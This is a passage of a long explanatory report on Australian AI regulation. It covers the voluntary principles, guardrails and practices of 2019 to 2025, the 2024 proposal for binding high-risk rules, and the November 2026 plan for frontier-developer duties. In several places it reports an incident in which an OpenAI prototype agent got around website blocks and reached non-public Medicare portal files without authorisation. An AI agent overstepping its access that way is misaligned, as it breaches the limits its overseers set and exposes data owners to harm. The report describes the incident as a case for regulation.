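# Australia's shift from voluntary guardrails to mandatory AI rules in November 2026

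## The November 2026 announcement and the policies before it

Australia has no general law on artificial intelligence. From 2019 until the middle of 2026, its federal government relied on voluntary guidance and on existing laws that also apply to AI, such as those on privacy and consumer protection. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the government would write binding safety and security duties for the companies that build the most capable AI models, and would create a regulator to enforce them.

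Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the duties would apply to all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The six duties range from security controls to rapid reporting of incidents. The regulator could impose what Albanese called "significant penalties", according to a Bloomberg story published by Business Standard, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026).

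The announcement committed the government to legislate but did not bind any company that day. Albanese told reporters that the government was still writing the legislation. The government had not named penalty amounts, published an estimate of compliance costs or set a date for introducing the law, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). More details were to follow after further consultation.

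On the same day it announced the six duties, the government released and accepted 18 recommendations from the Rapid Review, its inquiry into an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal. Some of these only ask the government to consider a step, such as requiring AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions). Accepting such a recommendation commits the government to less than announcing a duty does. For incident reporting, the government did both, since rapid notification is also one of the six duties.

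The duties are to go into the AI Standards legislation, a law that Albanese had promised in July 2026. Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024. Its name says little about safety because the government was already designing the law for other purposes when the November package added duties for frontier developers. When Albanese (2026) first described the new standards in his speech *AI in Australia's interests*, he gave most detail on where companies may build large data centres, how much power and water those centres use, and whether developers may train models on Australian books, music and journalism without the creators' control. He mentioned security but did not list duties for frontier developers.

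### Timeline

- 7 November 2019: The federal government published eight voluntary principles for businesses and public bodies, set out in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019).
- 2023: The government consulted the public and industry about AI. Ed Husic (2024), in *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*, summed up the response as a wish for stronger regulation; Husic was industry minister at the time.
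- 5 September 2024: The industry department released ten voluntary guardrails in its *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), with immediate effect. Alongside them it put out a consultation paper on making guardrails binding for AI in high-risk settings.
- August 2025: The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended against mandatory guardrails in an interim report. It preferred existing law, according to the law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update*.
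- 21 October 2025: The industry department published its Guidance for AI Adoption, which simplified the ten guardrails into six practices. These were voluntary too.
- 2 December 2025: The government released the National AI Plan, a date recorded in Clifford Chance's *Australia's National AI Plan 2025* (2026). The plan relied on existing law and existing regulators in place of the binding guardrails proposed in 2024.
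- 15 July 2026: Albanese promised "clear, consistent and mandatory" national standards for AI and set up the Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department to coordinate their design. The aim was to bring the legislation to Parliament early in 2027.
- August 2026: National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets the state and territory leaders, backed the plan, as the law firm Clayton Utz's *Nine governments, one rulebook* recounts. On 20 August both Houses of Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on AI, a step that Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *From patchwork to playbook*, expected to influence regulation for years.
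- September 2026: OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its agents had gained unauthorised access to the Medicare portal in June. The government commissioned the Rapid Review in response.
- 12 October 2026: The Joint Select Committee sent Albanese early advice. It wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).
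- 10 November 2026: Albanese announced the frontier duties and the regulator, and accepted the Rapid Review's recommendations.
- Late November 2026: The committee delivered its final report, with more than 40 recommendations. None of them was law, as Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* pointed out on 24 November.

The government changed direction on binding rules twice in about two years. It leaned towards them in September 2024, away from them in December 2025 and back towards them in July 2026. The November package differs from the 2024 proposal, and a government could adopt either without the other. The 2024 paper dealt with risky uses of AI across the economy, while the 2026 duties apply to a small group of companies that build the most advanced models, regardless of how customers use those models.

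The timing of the shift is also open to some debate. White & Case date a significant shift to the July speech, which seems right for data centres and AI training, but the firm commitment on the safety of the models themselves came in November.

### Frontier models, agents, developers and deployers

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so the group changes as new models are released. The Australian government describes frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. A statute will need a more precise definition that companies can apply to themselves. It could be based on the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, or the model's results on set tests. The government had not chosen a legal threshold when it announced the duties.

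An AI agent is a system that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps. It may search the web, open files or run code, and it chooses each step based on the last, often without a person approving each one. The difference from a chatbot matters here because an agent can cause trouble without anyone trying to misuse it. In the Medicare portal incident, the agent was researching public spending on medicines when it got around website blocks and reached non-public files. The model was an OpenAI prototype still in training, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A rule that applied only once a company released a model would not have covered it, which helps to explain why the proposed security controls cover development as well as deployment.

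Australian policy also distinguishes between AI developers and deployers. A developer designs, develops, tests and provides the technology. The industry department's *The 10 guardrails* defines a deployer as any individual or organisation that provides a product or service by supplying or using an AI system. The definition includes internal use, so a company that runs an AI tool only for its own staff is still a deployer.

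A hospital that licenses an AI system to sort patient referrals is a deployer, and the firm that built the system is a developer. If that firm built its system on another company's general-purpose model, that company is a developer too, though it may know nothing about the hospital. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it trains a model and sells a chatbot based on it. Much of the difficulty in regulating AI is in dividing responsibility among these organisations, because the hospital knows its patients but can't inspect the model, while the model's developer can inspect it but doesn't know the patients.

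### Technology-neutral law

A technology-neutral law applies to conduct regardless of the tool. For example, consumer law applies to a business that misleads its customers, whether it does so through a salesperson, a brochure or a chatbot. The National AI Plan relied heavily on this idea. Its safety chapter, the industry department's *Keep Australians safe*, describes Australia's legal frameworks as strong and "largely technology-neutral". It cites a Treasury review which found that Australians have the same strong consumer protections for AI products and services as for traditional ones.

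The alternative is a law written specifically for AI. Australia came close to seriously considering one in 2024, when Husic listed three ways to make the guardrails binding: adding them to existing laws, passing framework legislation to adapt those laws across the economy, or passing a single AI-specific law. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) still described Australia's approach as relying on technology-neutral laws and voluntary guidance, without a comprehensive AI Act.

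Technology-neutral law doesn't go out of date each time the technology changes, but much of it applies only to particular conduct or harm. A law against misleading customers, for example, provides little guidance on how a developer should secure an unreleased model, or on whether the developer must tell the government when an agent escapes its restrictions.

### Guidance, proposals, bills and Acts

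The word "mandatory" appeared in the title of Australia's 2024 AI consultation paper, in Albanese's July speech and in the November announcement. None of these has yet bound any company, because a policy must go through several stages before it becomes law.

Guidance is advice that a department can publish, revise or withdraw on its own authority. Ignoring it is not in itself illegal, although the same conduct may breach another law. The industry department says in *The legal landscape for AI in Australia* that the 2024 standard and its ten guardrails are voluntary and are not intended to create new legal obligations.

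The 2024 consultation on binding guardrails ran for four weeks and closed on 4 October. A consultation does not commit the government to legislate, even when it has argued that a law is needed. The industry department wrote in its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* that earlier consultations had shown the regulatory system to be "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Fifteen months later, the National AI Plan built on that same system.

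A bill is a proposed law that a minister or another member introduces into Parliament. The House of Representatives and the Senate must both pass it in the same form, and either can amend it. It becomes an Act when the Governor-General gives it royal assent. Its duties may not apply immediately, because an Act can set a later starting date for some or all of its parts. An Act can also let a minister or regulator make more detailed rules. These rules are also binding and are usually quicker to change than the Act, though either House can strike down most of them.

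As of 10 November 2026, the government had decided to legislate the frontier duties. It had never said the same of the 2024 guardrails. But it had no bill before Parliament, and it was still consulting on other parts of the legislation. In September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) had sought views on large data centres and AI training in a consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026).

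### Five questions for comparing the policies

A policy can define who it covers by how AI is used or by the models themselves. If a lender uses a modest, off-the-shelf model to turn down loan applicants, a rule about high-risk uses might well cover the lender, because its decisions affect people's access to a service, but a rule about frontier developers would not. The frontier rule is a better fit for a company training a very powerful model that it has not released to anyone. For the November package, much will also depend on what the bill treats as "operating in Australia", because the leading frontier developers are foreign companies and a firm can have millions of Australian users with few staff or servers in the country.

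Some requirements for companies concern process, such as keeping records or testing a model before release. Others concern disclosure, and a few concern results, such as keeping a serious risk under control. Process and disclosure are easier to verify than results, but a company can complete every required document and still release something dangerous, so a policy that requires only paperwork deserves some suspicion.

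Voluntary guidance leaves any checking to the organisation itself. The National AI Plan left oversight to existing regulators in their own fields and assigned the AI Safety Institute to test models and advise those regulators. The November announcement would add independent evaluation of frontier models and a dedicated regulator. The practical difficulty is access, because an evaluator can assess only what the developer allows it to see unless the law compels the developer to show more.

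Guidance and law differ most in the consequences of a breach. A company that disregarded the 2024 standard faced no penalty under it. In its November plan, the government promises significant penalties but gives no amounts, so it is not yet possible to judge whether they would matter to a company the size of OpenAI. The Rapid Review raised criminal liability, but the government has not yet drafted any offence.

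Voluntary guidance is easy to update, partly because nobody's legal position depends on the wording. The industry department reduced its ten guardrails to six practices thirteen months after publishing them. Once duties carry penalties, companies need to know what the rules are and when they will change, and Parliament has an interest in who gets to change them. Albanese said in July that the standards should have "the flexibility to keep pace with change" and that the government would not try to legislate for every possible risk. One of the six duties would therefore require companies to comply with standards as the government updates them. How much that duty demands will depend on who writes the updates and how much of the detail Parliament leaves to them.

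## Voluntary standards from 2019 to 2025

The federal government's voluntary AI advice became much more practical between the principles of 2019 and the six practices of 2025, but it never gave outsiders the power to check whether an organisation was following it.

### The AI Ethics Principles of 2019

The principles began with *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a discussion paper from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. The paper was open for comment until 31 May 2019, and the government settled on eight principles that November. Under these principles, AI systems should benefit people, society and the environment, respect human rights, be fair and accessible, protect privacy and work reliably for their intended purpose. People should be able to find out when AI significantly affects them, and to challenge the result. The people responsible for a system should be identifiable and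 accountable for what it does.

According to Global Government Forum's *Businesses to trial Australian government's AI principles* (2019), five companies signed up to try out the principles: Microsoft, Telstra, Flamingo AI and two of the country's largest banks, Commonwealth Bank and National Australia Bank.

The principles are hard to disagree with, partly because they leave so much undecided. A bank that agrees lending should be fair must still decide how to measure fairness and how large a difference between groups to accept. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources even left the meaning of "significant impact" to depend on context, although a significant impact is what triggers the right to challenge. It also wrote that systems with a significant impact on a person's rights should be open to external review, but the principles did not assign anyone to review them.

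### The ten guardrails, applied to one lender

By 2024 some organisations had good AI practices, but their approaches were inconsistent, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources thought this was causing confusion. It intended its Voluntary AI Safety Standard to give organisations a common starting point. The department wrote the first version mainly for deployers, because most Australian businesses that use AI are in that group, and deferred the more complex guidance for developers to the next version.

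Suppose a lender buys a credit-scoring system from a software company to help it decide on home loans. The lender is the deployer and the software company is the developer. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources uses a very similar case, a bank assessing home loan applicants, as an example of a purpose that raises the level of risk, because the decision significantly affects a person. To adopt the whole standard, the lender would work through all ten guardrails, which the department breaks down into detailed actions.

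1. Accountability: The lender names an overall owner for its use of AI, writes an AI strategy, plans how it will comply with the law and trains its staff. It also publishes its accountability process. Its leaders cannot outsource their accountability, so buying the system from another company does not pass the responsibility on.
2. Risk management: The lender decides how much risk it will tolerate and assesses the system for its actual use, including the harm to people it wrongly turns down. It repeats the assessment if the system or its use changes. One risk the department singles out is over-reliance, which here would mean loan officers approving whatever the score suggests.
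3. Data and security: The lender finds out what data the developer used to train and test the system, where the data came from and who has the right to use it. It also applies Australia's privacy principles and the Essential Eight, a set of cybersecurity measures, to the system.
4. Testing and monitoring: The lender sets a measurable pass mark for each harm it has identified. One might be a limit on how much the rate of wrongly refused applicants can differ between age groups. It tests the system on data that played no part in training, and the accountable person then decides whether to use it. After launch, the lender monitors the results and either arranges regular audits or records why it doesn't need them.
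5. Human control: The lender puts a competent person in charge of the system, with the authority to intervene. In practice, a credit manager should be able to overrule a score or stop using the system altogether.
6. Telling people about AI: The lender tells applicants that AI plays a part in its decisions. The department also advises organisations to choose systems that are easier to explain where possible, which could count against a slightly more accurate system that nobody can interpret.
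7. Challenges: A refused applicant can question the decision, ask for a remedy and get a response. The lender makes one person responsible for overseeing these complaints.
8. Information from suppliers: The developer tells the lender what the system can and cannot do, how it performed in tests, and what risks and biases are known. The lender reports faults and unexpected bias back. The developer may hold back commercially sensitive information, a large exception for a company whose scoring formula is its main asset.
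9. Records: The lender keeps an inventory of its AI systems, with the purpose, data, test results, risks and accountable people for each. The records should be good enough for an outsider to assess whether the lender is following the guardrails.
10. Affected people: The lender works out which groups the system affects, asks about their needs, and checks for unfair bias and barriers to access. It might talk to recent migrants, for example, who may have short credit histories in Australia.

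The lender needs to know whom the system affects (guardrail 10) before it can assess the risks (guardrail 2), so it cannot work through the guardrails in numerical order. The department advises starting the risk assessment by identifying who is affected.

A lender that did all this conscientiously would know a great deal about its credit-scoring system, but it would also be assessing itself, because it sets the criteria for passing, decides whether an audit is necessary and picks the auditors. The first nine guardrails closely matched those in the binding proposal that the government released alongside the standard. For the tenth, the binding version required a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that a system meets the rules, whereas the voluntary version called for engagement with affected people.

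### From ten guardrails to six practices

The National AI Centre, the part of the industry department that produced the standard, began revising it in late 2024. According to the Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), technical experts and professionals with more experience of AI valued the standard as a framework for comparing their own practices, but most people in industry wanted something shorter and easier to act on, particularly for small and medium-sized businesses.

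The result came out in October 2025 in two editions. The shorter one, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), is for organisations early in adopting AI and divides each practice into actions for getting started and next steps. The table roughly matches the six practices to the earlier guardrails.

| Practice in 2025 | Similar guardrails in 2024 | How the lender would start |
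|---|---|---|
| Decide who is accountable | 1 | Put a senior leader in charge and write an AI policy |
| Understand impacts and plan accordingly | 7 and 10 | Assess whom the scoring system affects and let applicants challenge decisions |
| Measure and manage risks | 2 | Screen the system for risks that are unacceptable or need closer attention |
| Share essential information | 6, 8 and 9 | Enter the system in a register and tell applicants about it |
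| Test and monitor | 3 and 4 | Ask the supplier for proof of testing, then test and monitor the system itself |
| Maintain human control | 5 | Make sure a person can pause, override or shut down the system |

The long edition, for governance professionals and technical experts, keeps all the practices in the 2024 standard and adds more for developers. The change from ten to six was therefore mostly a reorganisation for anyone who uses the long edition. A lender making decisions about home loans probably should use it. A small business that reads only the short edition has much less to do.

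The new material for developers in the long edition of the industry department's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) warns that even the developers of frontier AI systems don't fully understand them, and that nobody can evaluate every possible use. It gives the example of a general-purpose chatbot that could write malware and "autonomously hack into critical systems". About eight months later, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal. The government had already identified this kind of risk, but its advice to frontier developers was voluntary, like its advice to lenders.

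### How voluntary guidance can change what companies do

The most direct reason for an organisation to follow a standard it has no legal duty to follow is that a customer insists on it. Most deployers rely on AI from other companies, so the department added advice on dealing with suppliers to most of the guardrails, and it repeatedly tells deployers to put any agreed terms in their contracts. If a software company signs a contract promising a lender test results and prompt notice of faults, the lender can enforce that promise even though the standard has no legal force.

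How far this goes depends on bargaining power. A large bank can threaten to buy elsewhere, while a small lender that wants a leading product often has to accept the supplier's usual terms.

Another reason is that the department aligned the guardrails with ISO/IEC 42001, the leading international standard on managing AI within an organisation, and with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A software company that sells in several countries may already follow one of these, and so already meet much of the Australian standard. That makes adoption cheaper, but it also means that some companies that report following the Australian standard may have changed very little because of it.

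Companies also had reason to prepare for a law. The department said that the 2024 standard indicated what future legislation might look like, and that an organisation's records could be used in later conformity assessments. Starting early would have made sense for a lender that expected binding rules within a year or two. This incentive weakened considerably in December 2025, when the government set aside the binding guardrails.

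Finally, a court might consider the standard when deciding whether a company had been careful enough. An organisation can be liable in negligence if it fails to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to someone to whom it owes a duty of care. The department lists negligence, along with company directors' duties, among the laws that may apply when an AI system is not secure enough. Someone harmed by the lender's system could cite the guardrails as a published account of what a careful lender would have done, and a lender that had followed them could cite them in its defence. A court would not have to accept either argument, since the standard creates no legal duties and a company can follow it and still be careless.

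A lender that advertised its adoption of the standard but did not follow it could also be breaking consumer law, which already prohibits misleading customers.

### What organisations believed and what they did

The best evidence on whether these voluntary measures worked is the Responsible AI Index, a survey by the research firm Fifth Quadrant that the industry department sponsors through the National AI Centre. For the latest edition, the *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), Fifth Quadrant recruited 418 people from an online business panel who lead or strongly influence AI strategy in their organisations. It surveyed them between 2 April and 5 May 2025, about seven months after the standard came out. Their organisations all had at least 20 employees and were already using AI or introducing it.

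Fifth Quadrant asked about 45 practices, which it matched to the ten guardrails. An organisation got two points for each practice it had implemented and one for each it planned to. The firm grouped the practices into five areas, such as fairness and transparency, and weighted the areas equally to produce a score out of 100. The average was 43, compared with 44 in Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024).

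This scoring is generous. An organisation that had implemented nothing but planned to implement everything would score 50, which is above the average and high enough to put it in the group that Fifth Quadrant calls "Implementing".

A third of respondents said their organisation had the Voluntary AI Safety Standard in place, and 46% said the same of the 2019 principles. These figures are respectable for optional guidance, but respondents' answers about specific practices are less encouraging. Fifth Quadrant asked them to rate their organisation's performance on most of the guardrails, counted 8 or more out of 10 as high confidence, and compared the ratings with what the organisations had done. While 57% were highly confident about explaining decisions and letting people contest them, only 30% had a way to remedy harm that a system caused to members of the public. Similarly, 56% were highly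 confident about monitoring and auditing, but 31% had mechanisms for ongoing audits. Confidence and practice were closest on record-keeping, at 52% and 49%.

The widest gap was on human oversight, where 58% were highly confident and 23% had implemented the matching practice, specific controls for AI systems that learn or act autonomously. The comparison is somewhat unfair because those controls are a demanding test. When asked about the simpler step of letting a person intervene in critical decisions, 37% said they had done it. That seems closer to what respondents were rating, and using it cuts the gap from 35 percentage points to 21.

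Other published figures also need care. Fifth Quadrant gives the gap for testing and monitoring as 33 points, although its own paired figures give a gap of between 20 and 25. The Australian Government and the law firm Maddocks both attribute a much larger gap to the 2025 Index: 78% of respondents agreed with statements about their ethical performance, while 29% had implemented the relevant practices. Those figures do not appear in Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025), which reports the gap for each guardrail separately.

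The most relevant result for the lender is that only 21% of organisations had assessed a vendor's claims about the performance of a third-party or opaque model, although two-thirds used AI systems from outside vendors. No practice on the list was less common. Some respondents may not have needed to assess such claims because they built their own systems, but the figure is still low for a step that so much of the standard depends on.

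The survey's respondents described their own organisations, and nobody checked their answers. The sample leaves out the smallest businesses, and people who join a business panel may not be typical. The Index also cannot show how organisations would have behaved without the standard, or whether a law would have worked better.

Newer results suggest less overconfidence. Nearly 250 organisations later scored themselves with an online version of the Index, and their average was 44, according to Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*. Only 17% had oversight measures designed for autonomous systems. The organisations rated their ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10, whereas respondents to the 2025 survey gave their organisations 7.4 on a similar question about building responsible AI. Fifth Quadrant concluded that the newer group was not overstating its progress. Organisations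 that volunteer for an assessment may well be more self-critical than most, so the two results can both be right. Both show that safeguards for systems already in use are uncommon.

### The case for voluntary standards, and what they cannot compel

The government can produce guidance quickly. According to the Gradient Institute's *Impact Report 2025*, the National AI Centre brought in the institute in July 2025 to help write practical guidance. The six practices were published by October. A bill on the same subjects would almost certainly have taken longer. Guidance is also easier to revise as the government learns what works, since the department could rewrite the 2024 standard when businesses asked for something easier to use.

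Voluntary guidance also places few demands on the organisations that use it, at least in principle. They can begin with a few steps and add more as their use of AI grows, without fees or inspections. But they still have to read the guidance and work out what applies to them. *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) found more than 7,000 recommended practices in 52 reports, and argued that many organisations lack the time and expertise to sort through such material. In the Australian survey, organisations with 20 to 99 employees scored 40 on the Index, compared with 47 for those with at least 1,000. The shorter 2025 edition and its templates should help, but the survey took place too early to measure their effect.

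The main objection to voluntary standards is that they cannot force anyone to disclose information or submit to outside testing. The lender's supplier can refuse to show its test results, leaving the lender to buy elsewhere or go without the results. The lender can also decline independent testing, and a refused applicant has no right under the standard to demand it. Even in its 2025 guidance, the department only suggests that organisations "consider" independent testing for uses that need closer attention.

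Defenders of the voluntary approach can point out that contracts fill this gap for a large bank with a determined procurement team. But the 21% figure suggests that many buyers don't check, and a contract between the lender and its supplier does nothing for the applicant. Contracts also don't help while a developer is still training an AI model, because there may be no customer yet to ask for anything.

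Existing law already lets courts and regulators demand documents once an applicant sues or a regulator starts an investigation, and the records kept under guardrail 9 would then be very useful. But someone has to suspect a problem first. A person turned down because of a biased credit score sees only the refusal, and would need to know how the system treated thousands of other applicants to recognise the bias.

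Compulsory testing would probably waste money for most uses of AI. The department's own example of a low-risk system is an algorithm that suggests when to reorder stock, where the likely harm is a late delivery. That is a good reason to exempt the stock system, but not much of a reason to exempt home loan decisions. The government seemed to accept this distinction in September 2024, when it left the guardrails voluntary for organisations in general and proposed making them binding in high-risk settings.

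## The 2024 proposal for binding guardrails on high-risk AI

The government's September 2024 proposal never became a bill, but it described in some detail whom binding rules might cover, what they might require and what kind of law might contain them.

### From consultation to proposal

The government had started seeking views on AI regulation more than a year earlier, in a consultation that ran from 1 June to 4 August 2023, according to its *Safe and responsible AI in Australia consultation*. The consultation received 510 submissions, according to a later Senate inquiry's report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The Australian Government noted that more than a fifth came from individuals.

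Respondents broadly favoured compulsory rules that became stricter as the risk increased, but they disagreed about the kind of law. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones. Almost the same disagreement recurred in 2024.

The government published its interim response on 17 January 2024. It concluded that existing laws did not do enough to prevent AI from causing harm, and that the speed and scale of AI could make some harms irreversible. The government also wanted low-risk uses to continue largely unimpeded. According to the law firm Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI*, the government had decided to regulate AI but had not decided whether to do so by amending existing laws. iTnews' *Gov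 considers mandatory guardrails for AI* reported that the government was already considering some form of certification.

From February to June 2024, a temporary group of experts in law, ethics and technology advised the government on how to define high-risk AI and what to require of it. *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024), published by ADM+S, a research centre with three professors in the group, says the experts led the development of the proposal. The resulting proposal was the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024).

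The department's main argument for new rules was that most existing laws respond to harm after it happens. Many also apply to the organisation that uses an AI system but not to the one that built it. People who suffer harm may struggle to prove what went wrong, and lawsuits are slow and expensive. The department therefore wanted duties that applied before a system reached the public, and pointed out that Australia already has such duties for medicines and medical devices. It limited the guardrails to high-risk AI, so which systems they covered depended on how it defined that term.

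### The test for high-risk uses

An AI system could come under the guardrails because of how an organisation intended to use it or how someone could foreseeably use it. The organisation would assess that use against six principles, five on the kinds of harm the system could cause and one on how severe and widespread the harm could be.

The department described one clear example of a high-risk system, an automated CV scanner that determines whether someone is suitable for a job. The department was less definite about automated rostering, which it said "could be considered high-risk". It gave only brief reasons for both, so the table fills in the rest of the test.

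| Principle | CV scanner | Rostering system |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rights | Could discriminate by sex or race | Could disadvantage parents and other carers |
| Physical or mental health and safety | Probably a small risk | Could cause fatigue if it spaces shifts badly |
| Legal or similarly significant effects | Affects whether a person can get work | Could cut a person's hours or make it impossible to stay in the job |
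| Groups and the collective rights of cultural groups | Could repeat the same bias at every employer that uses it | Could shut carers out of some workplaces |
| Economy, society, environment and rule of law | Matters mainly if much of the job market relies on it | Probably a small risk |
| Severity and extent | Serious for each person it wrongly rejects, and possibly for thousands of applicants | Depends on how likely the harm is and how easily staff can get a roster changed |

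The CV scanner is high-risk mostly because of the decisions it is used to make. The danger is also well known, since the department could cite a CV-screening system that systematically discriminated against women applying for software engineering jobs.

Whether a rostering system is high-risk depends much more on the employer. Suppose two supermarkets buy the same system. One lets staff enter their caring duties, and a manager fixes any shifts that don't work. The other lets the system assign shifts, gives staff no way to object, and cuts the hours of people who miss them. The second supermarket's use looks high-risk, while the first could reasonably argue that its use isn't. The department thought a system that fills in payroll forms from existing attendance records was unlikely to be high-risk, whoever used it.

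Facial recognition raises similar problems. The department did not consider it high-risk when used to unlock a personal phone. For other uses, such as retailers' anti-theft trials, the classification would depend on what the organisation did with the results and whether they affected someone's rights, safety or access to services.

The principle on rights was awkward to draft because Australia has no federal human rights charter and its federal human rights laws deal largely with discrimination. The department therefore added the country's obligations under international human rights law and allowed for justified interference with rights, for example to protect public safety.

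The principle on severity creates a problem by counting how effectively an organisation's existing measures reduce the risk. The first supermarket could conclude that its manager's checks make the system low-risk, so the guardrails don't apply. But then the guardrails wouldn't require it to keep making those checks.

The organisation would also be judging its own system, and would have a financial interest in finding the risk low. A fixed list of high-risk uses, like those in the European Union's AI Act and a Canadian bill, would leave less room for self-interested judgement. The department worried that a list could catch harmless uses in sensitive fields, as the payroll example suggests. The EU exempts some of these uses, including AI that performs only a narrow procedural task. The department left open the choice between principles and a list, and asked whether the government should ban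 some uses. It proposed to treat defence and national security separately.

### General-purpose models

The test works poorly for a model that people can use for almost anything. The department defined a general-purpose model as one that can be used, or adapted for use, for a variety of purposes. Its developer can't assess every use in advance, and a particular harm may become foreseeable only when it is too late to prevent. The department therefore proposed a separate way to apply the guardrails to these models, regardless of how they are used.

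The proposal was inconsistent about which general-purpose models it would cover. It first described the category as only "advanced, highly-capable" models, but later proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models. The difference matters a lot to a small company with a modest language model. The department asked whether it would be better to use a threshold based on computing power, such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations, or advice from a scientific panel. Canada's bill covered all general-purpose models. The EU sets some requirements for all of them and adds more for those that pose a "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause harm on a very large scale.

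Developers of general-purpose models would have had to test them for dangerous capabilities by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Any organisation training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would also have had to disclose the training run to the Australian government.

Most of the 2024 paper is about uses of AI, but its proposal would also have covered frontier developers, two years before the government announced its planned duties for them. The proposal was weaker on incidents because it would have had deployers report serious failures to developers, whereas the November 2026 plan would require frontier companies to notify the government. Under the 2024 proposal, the government might have known that OpenAI was training the prototype involved in the Medicare portal incident, but the guardrails set no deadline for telling the government about the intrusion.

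### What the binding version added

Under the binding version, an organisation could no longer choose which guardrails to follow, and it would have to give its records to the relevant authorities on request. Developers would also have substantial duties.

The department wanted each duty to fall on whoever was best able to deal with the risk, based on their access to information and ability to change the system. For the CV scanner, the software company is the developer and the employer is the deployer. The software company knows what data it used to train the model, so it would check the quality of that data and record its sources. Before selling the scanner, it would test the model's performance and design the system so people could oversee it. It would also explain the system's capabilities, limitations and risks to the employer.

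The employer would train the people in charge of the scanner to understand its results, and tell applicants that AI was being used to help decide who got the job. Only the employer would have to give applicants a way to complain. It would also monitor the system and tell the software company about new risks.

This division is harder to make when a deployer changes the system. A developer that runs a model on its own computers and sells access keeps most of the control. If it releases the model publicly, the employer could retrain it on the CVs of past recruits and introduce a bias that the developer never saw. Under the EU's law, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system counts as its developer. The department asked how much a deployer should be able to change a system before Australia also treats it as the developer.

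The largest addition was the formal check in the tenth guardrail, the conformity assessment. It would work like this for the CV scanner:

1. The software company gathers its records on the system's design, data, testing, risks and human oversight, along with its published accountability process.
2. An assessor compares these with the requirements of the guardrails before the scanner goes on the market.
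3. If the scanner passes, the company receives a certificate, which it can show to customers and the public.
4. The company repeats the assessment periodically. A new one is also necessary if someone retrains the system or makes another change that significantly affects compliance, and this could fall to the employer.

The department had not decided whether the assessor would be the developer, an independent company, or a government body or regulator. The choice would depend partly on whether enough people had the right expertise, and the department thought the short-term choice might differ from the long-term one.

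This was a large gap in the proposal. If the software company could assess itself, the conformity assessment would resemble the self-assessment under the voluntary standard, although issuing a false certificate would be much riskier if a regulator could demand the records behind it. An independent assessor would provide a more credible check but add costs and delays, particularly for systems that change often. The department was already concerned about small businesses and suggested they might keep less detailed records.

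### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The department set out three legal options. Suppose that the company behind the CV scanner also sells a version that helps landlords choose tenants.

The government could amend existing laws one field at a time. Employers, landlords and their regulators already know these laws, and the government could learn from early changes before making others. A company that works in only one field would also face less duplication. But the software company might face different definitions of high-risk AI in employment and housing, or find that one regulator had acted while the other had different priorities or lacked technical staff. The department also warned that this approach could impose duties before sale only in fields where the law already allowed them, as it does for medical devices. The approach might therefore have little effect on how the company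 builds its scanner.

A framework law would put the definitions and guardrails in one place. Existing regulators would enforce them with their existing penalties, but only after Parliament amended other laws to refer to them. Both versions of the software would probably come under the same definition of high-risk AI. But if employment law gave its regulator no power over software developers, the framework law would not add any. Several government agencies would also have to agree to change their laws at about the same time.

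An AI Act would impose the duties directly on both developers and deployers across the whole economy. An independent regulator, which could be an existing body with a larger role, would enforce them where existing regulators could not. If the law for a particular field was at least as strict, it could take precedence, so a maker of medical software might deal only with the medical devices regulator. The department based this option on the Canadian bill, which Canada's Parliament had not passed. The department noted that an AI Act could create duplicate rules, that regulators would have to coordinate, and that setting up a new regulator would take time and money.

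The department did not recommend an option, but it criticised the first most. It expected field-by-field amendments to produce inconsistent rules and thought the government might also need parts of the other options. Its case for regulation depended on preventing harm during development. Anyone who accepted that case had good reason to prefer an AI Act, the only option that could impose duties on developers in every field without relying on the scope of older laws.

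### What the submissions argued

Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) reported in *Taking responsibility* that the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October 2024, less than two weeks after the consultation closed. Lawyers and academics who responded tended to accept the need for change. In *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), the Law Council of Australia called the consultation paper thoughtful and agreed that current law might not provide adequate remedies for some harms. Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) said in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* that neither the laws nor the systems for enforcing them were fit for purpose.

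The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (HTI, 2024) wanted new legislation to build on existing laws and to deal with enforcement directly. One option it discussed was a new cause of action, which would let people go to court themselves. Someone rejected by a CV scanner could then sue even if the regulator was too busy to act, but would still need evidence about how the scanner worked.

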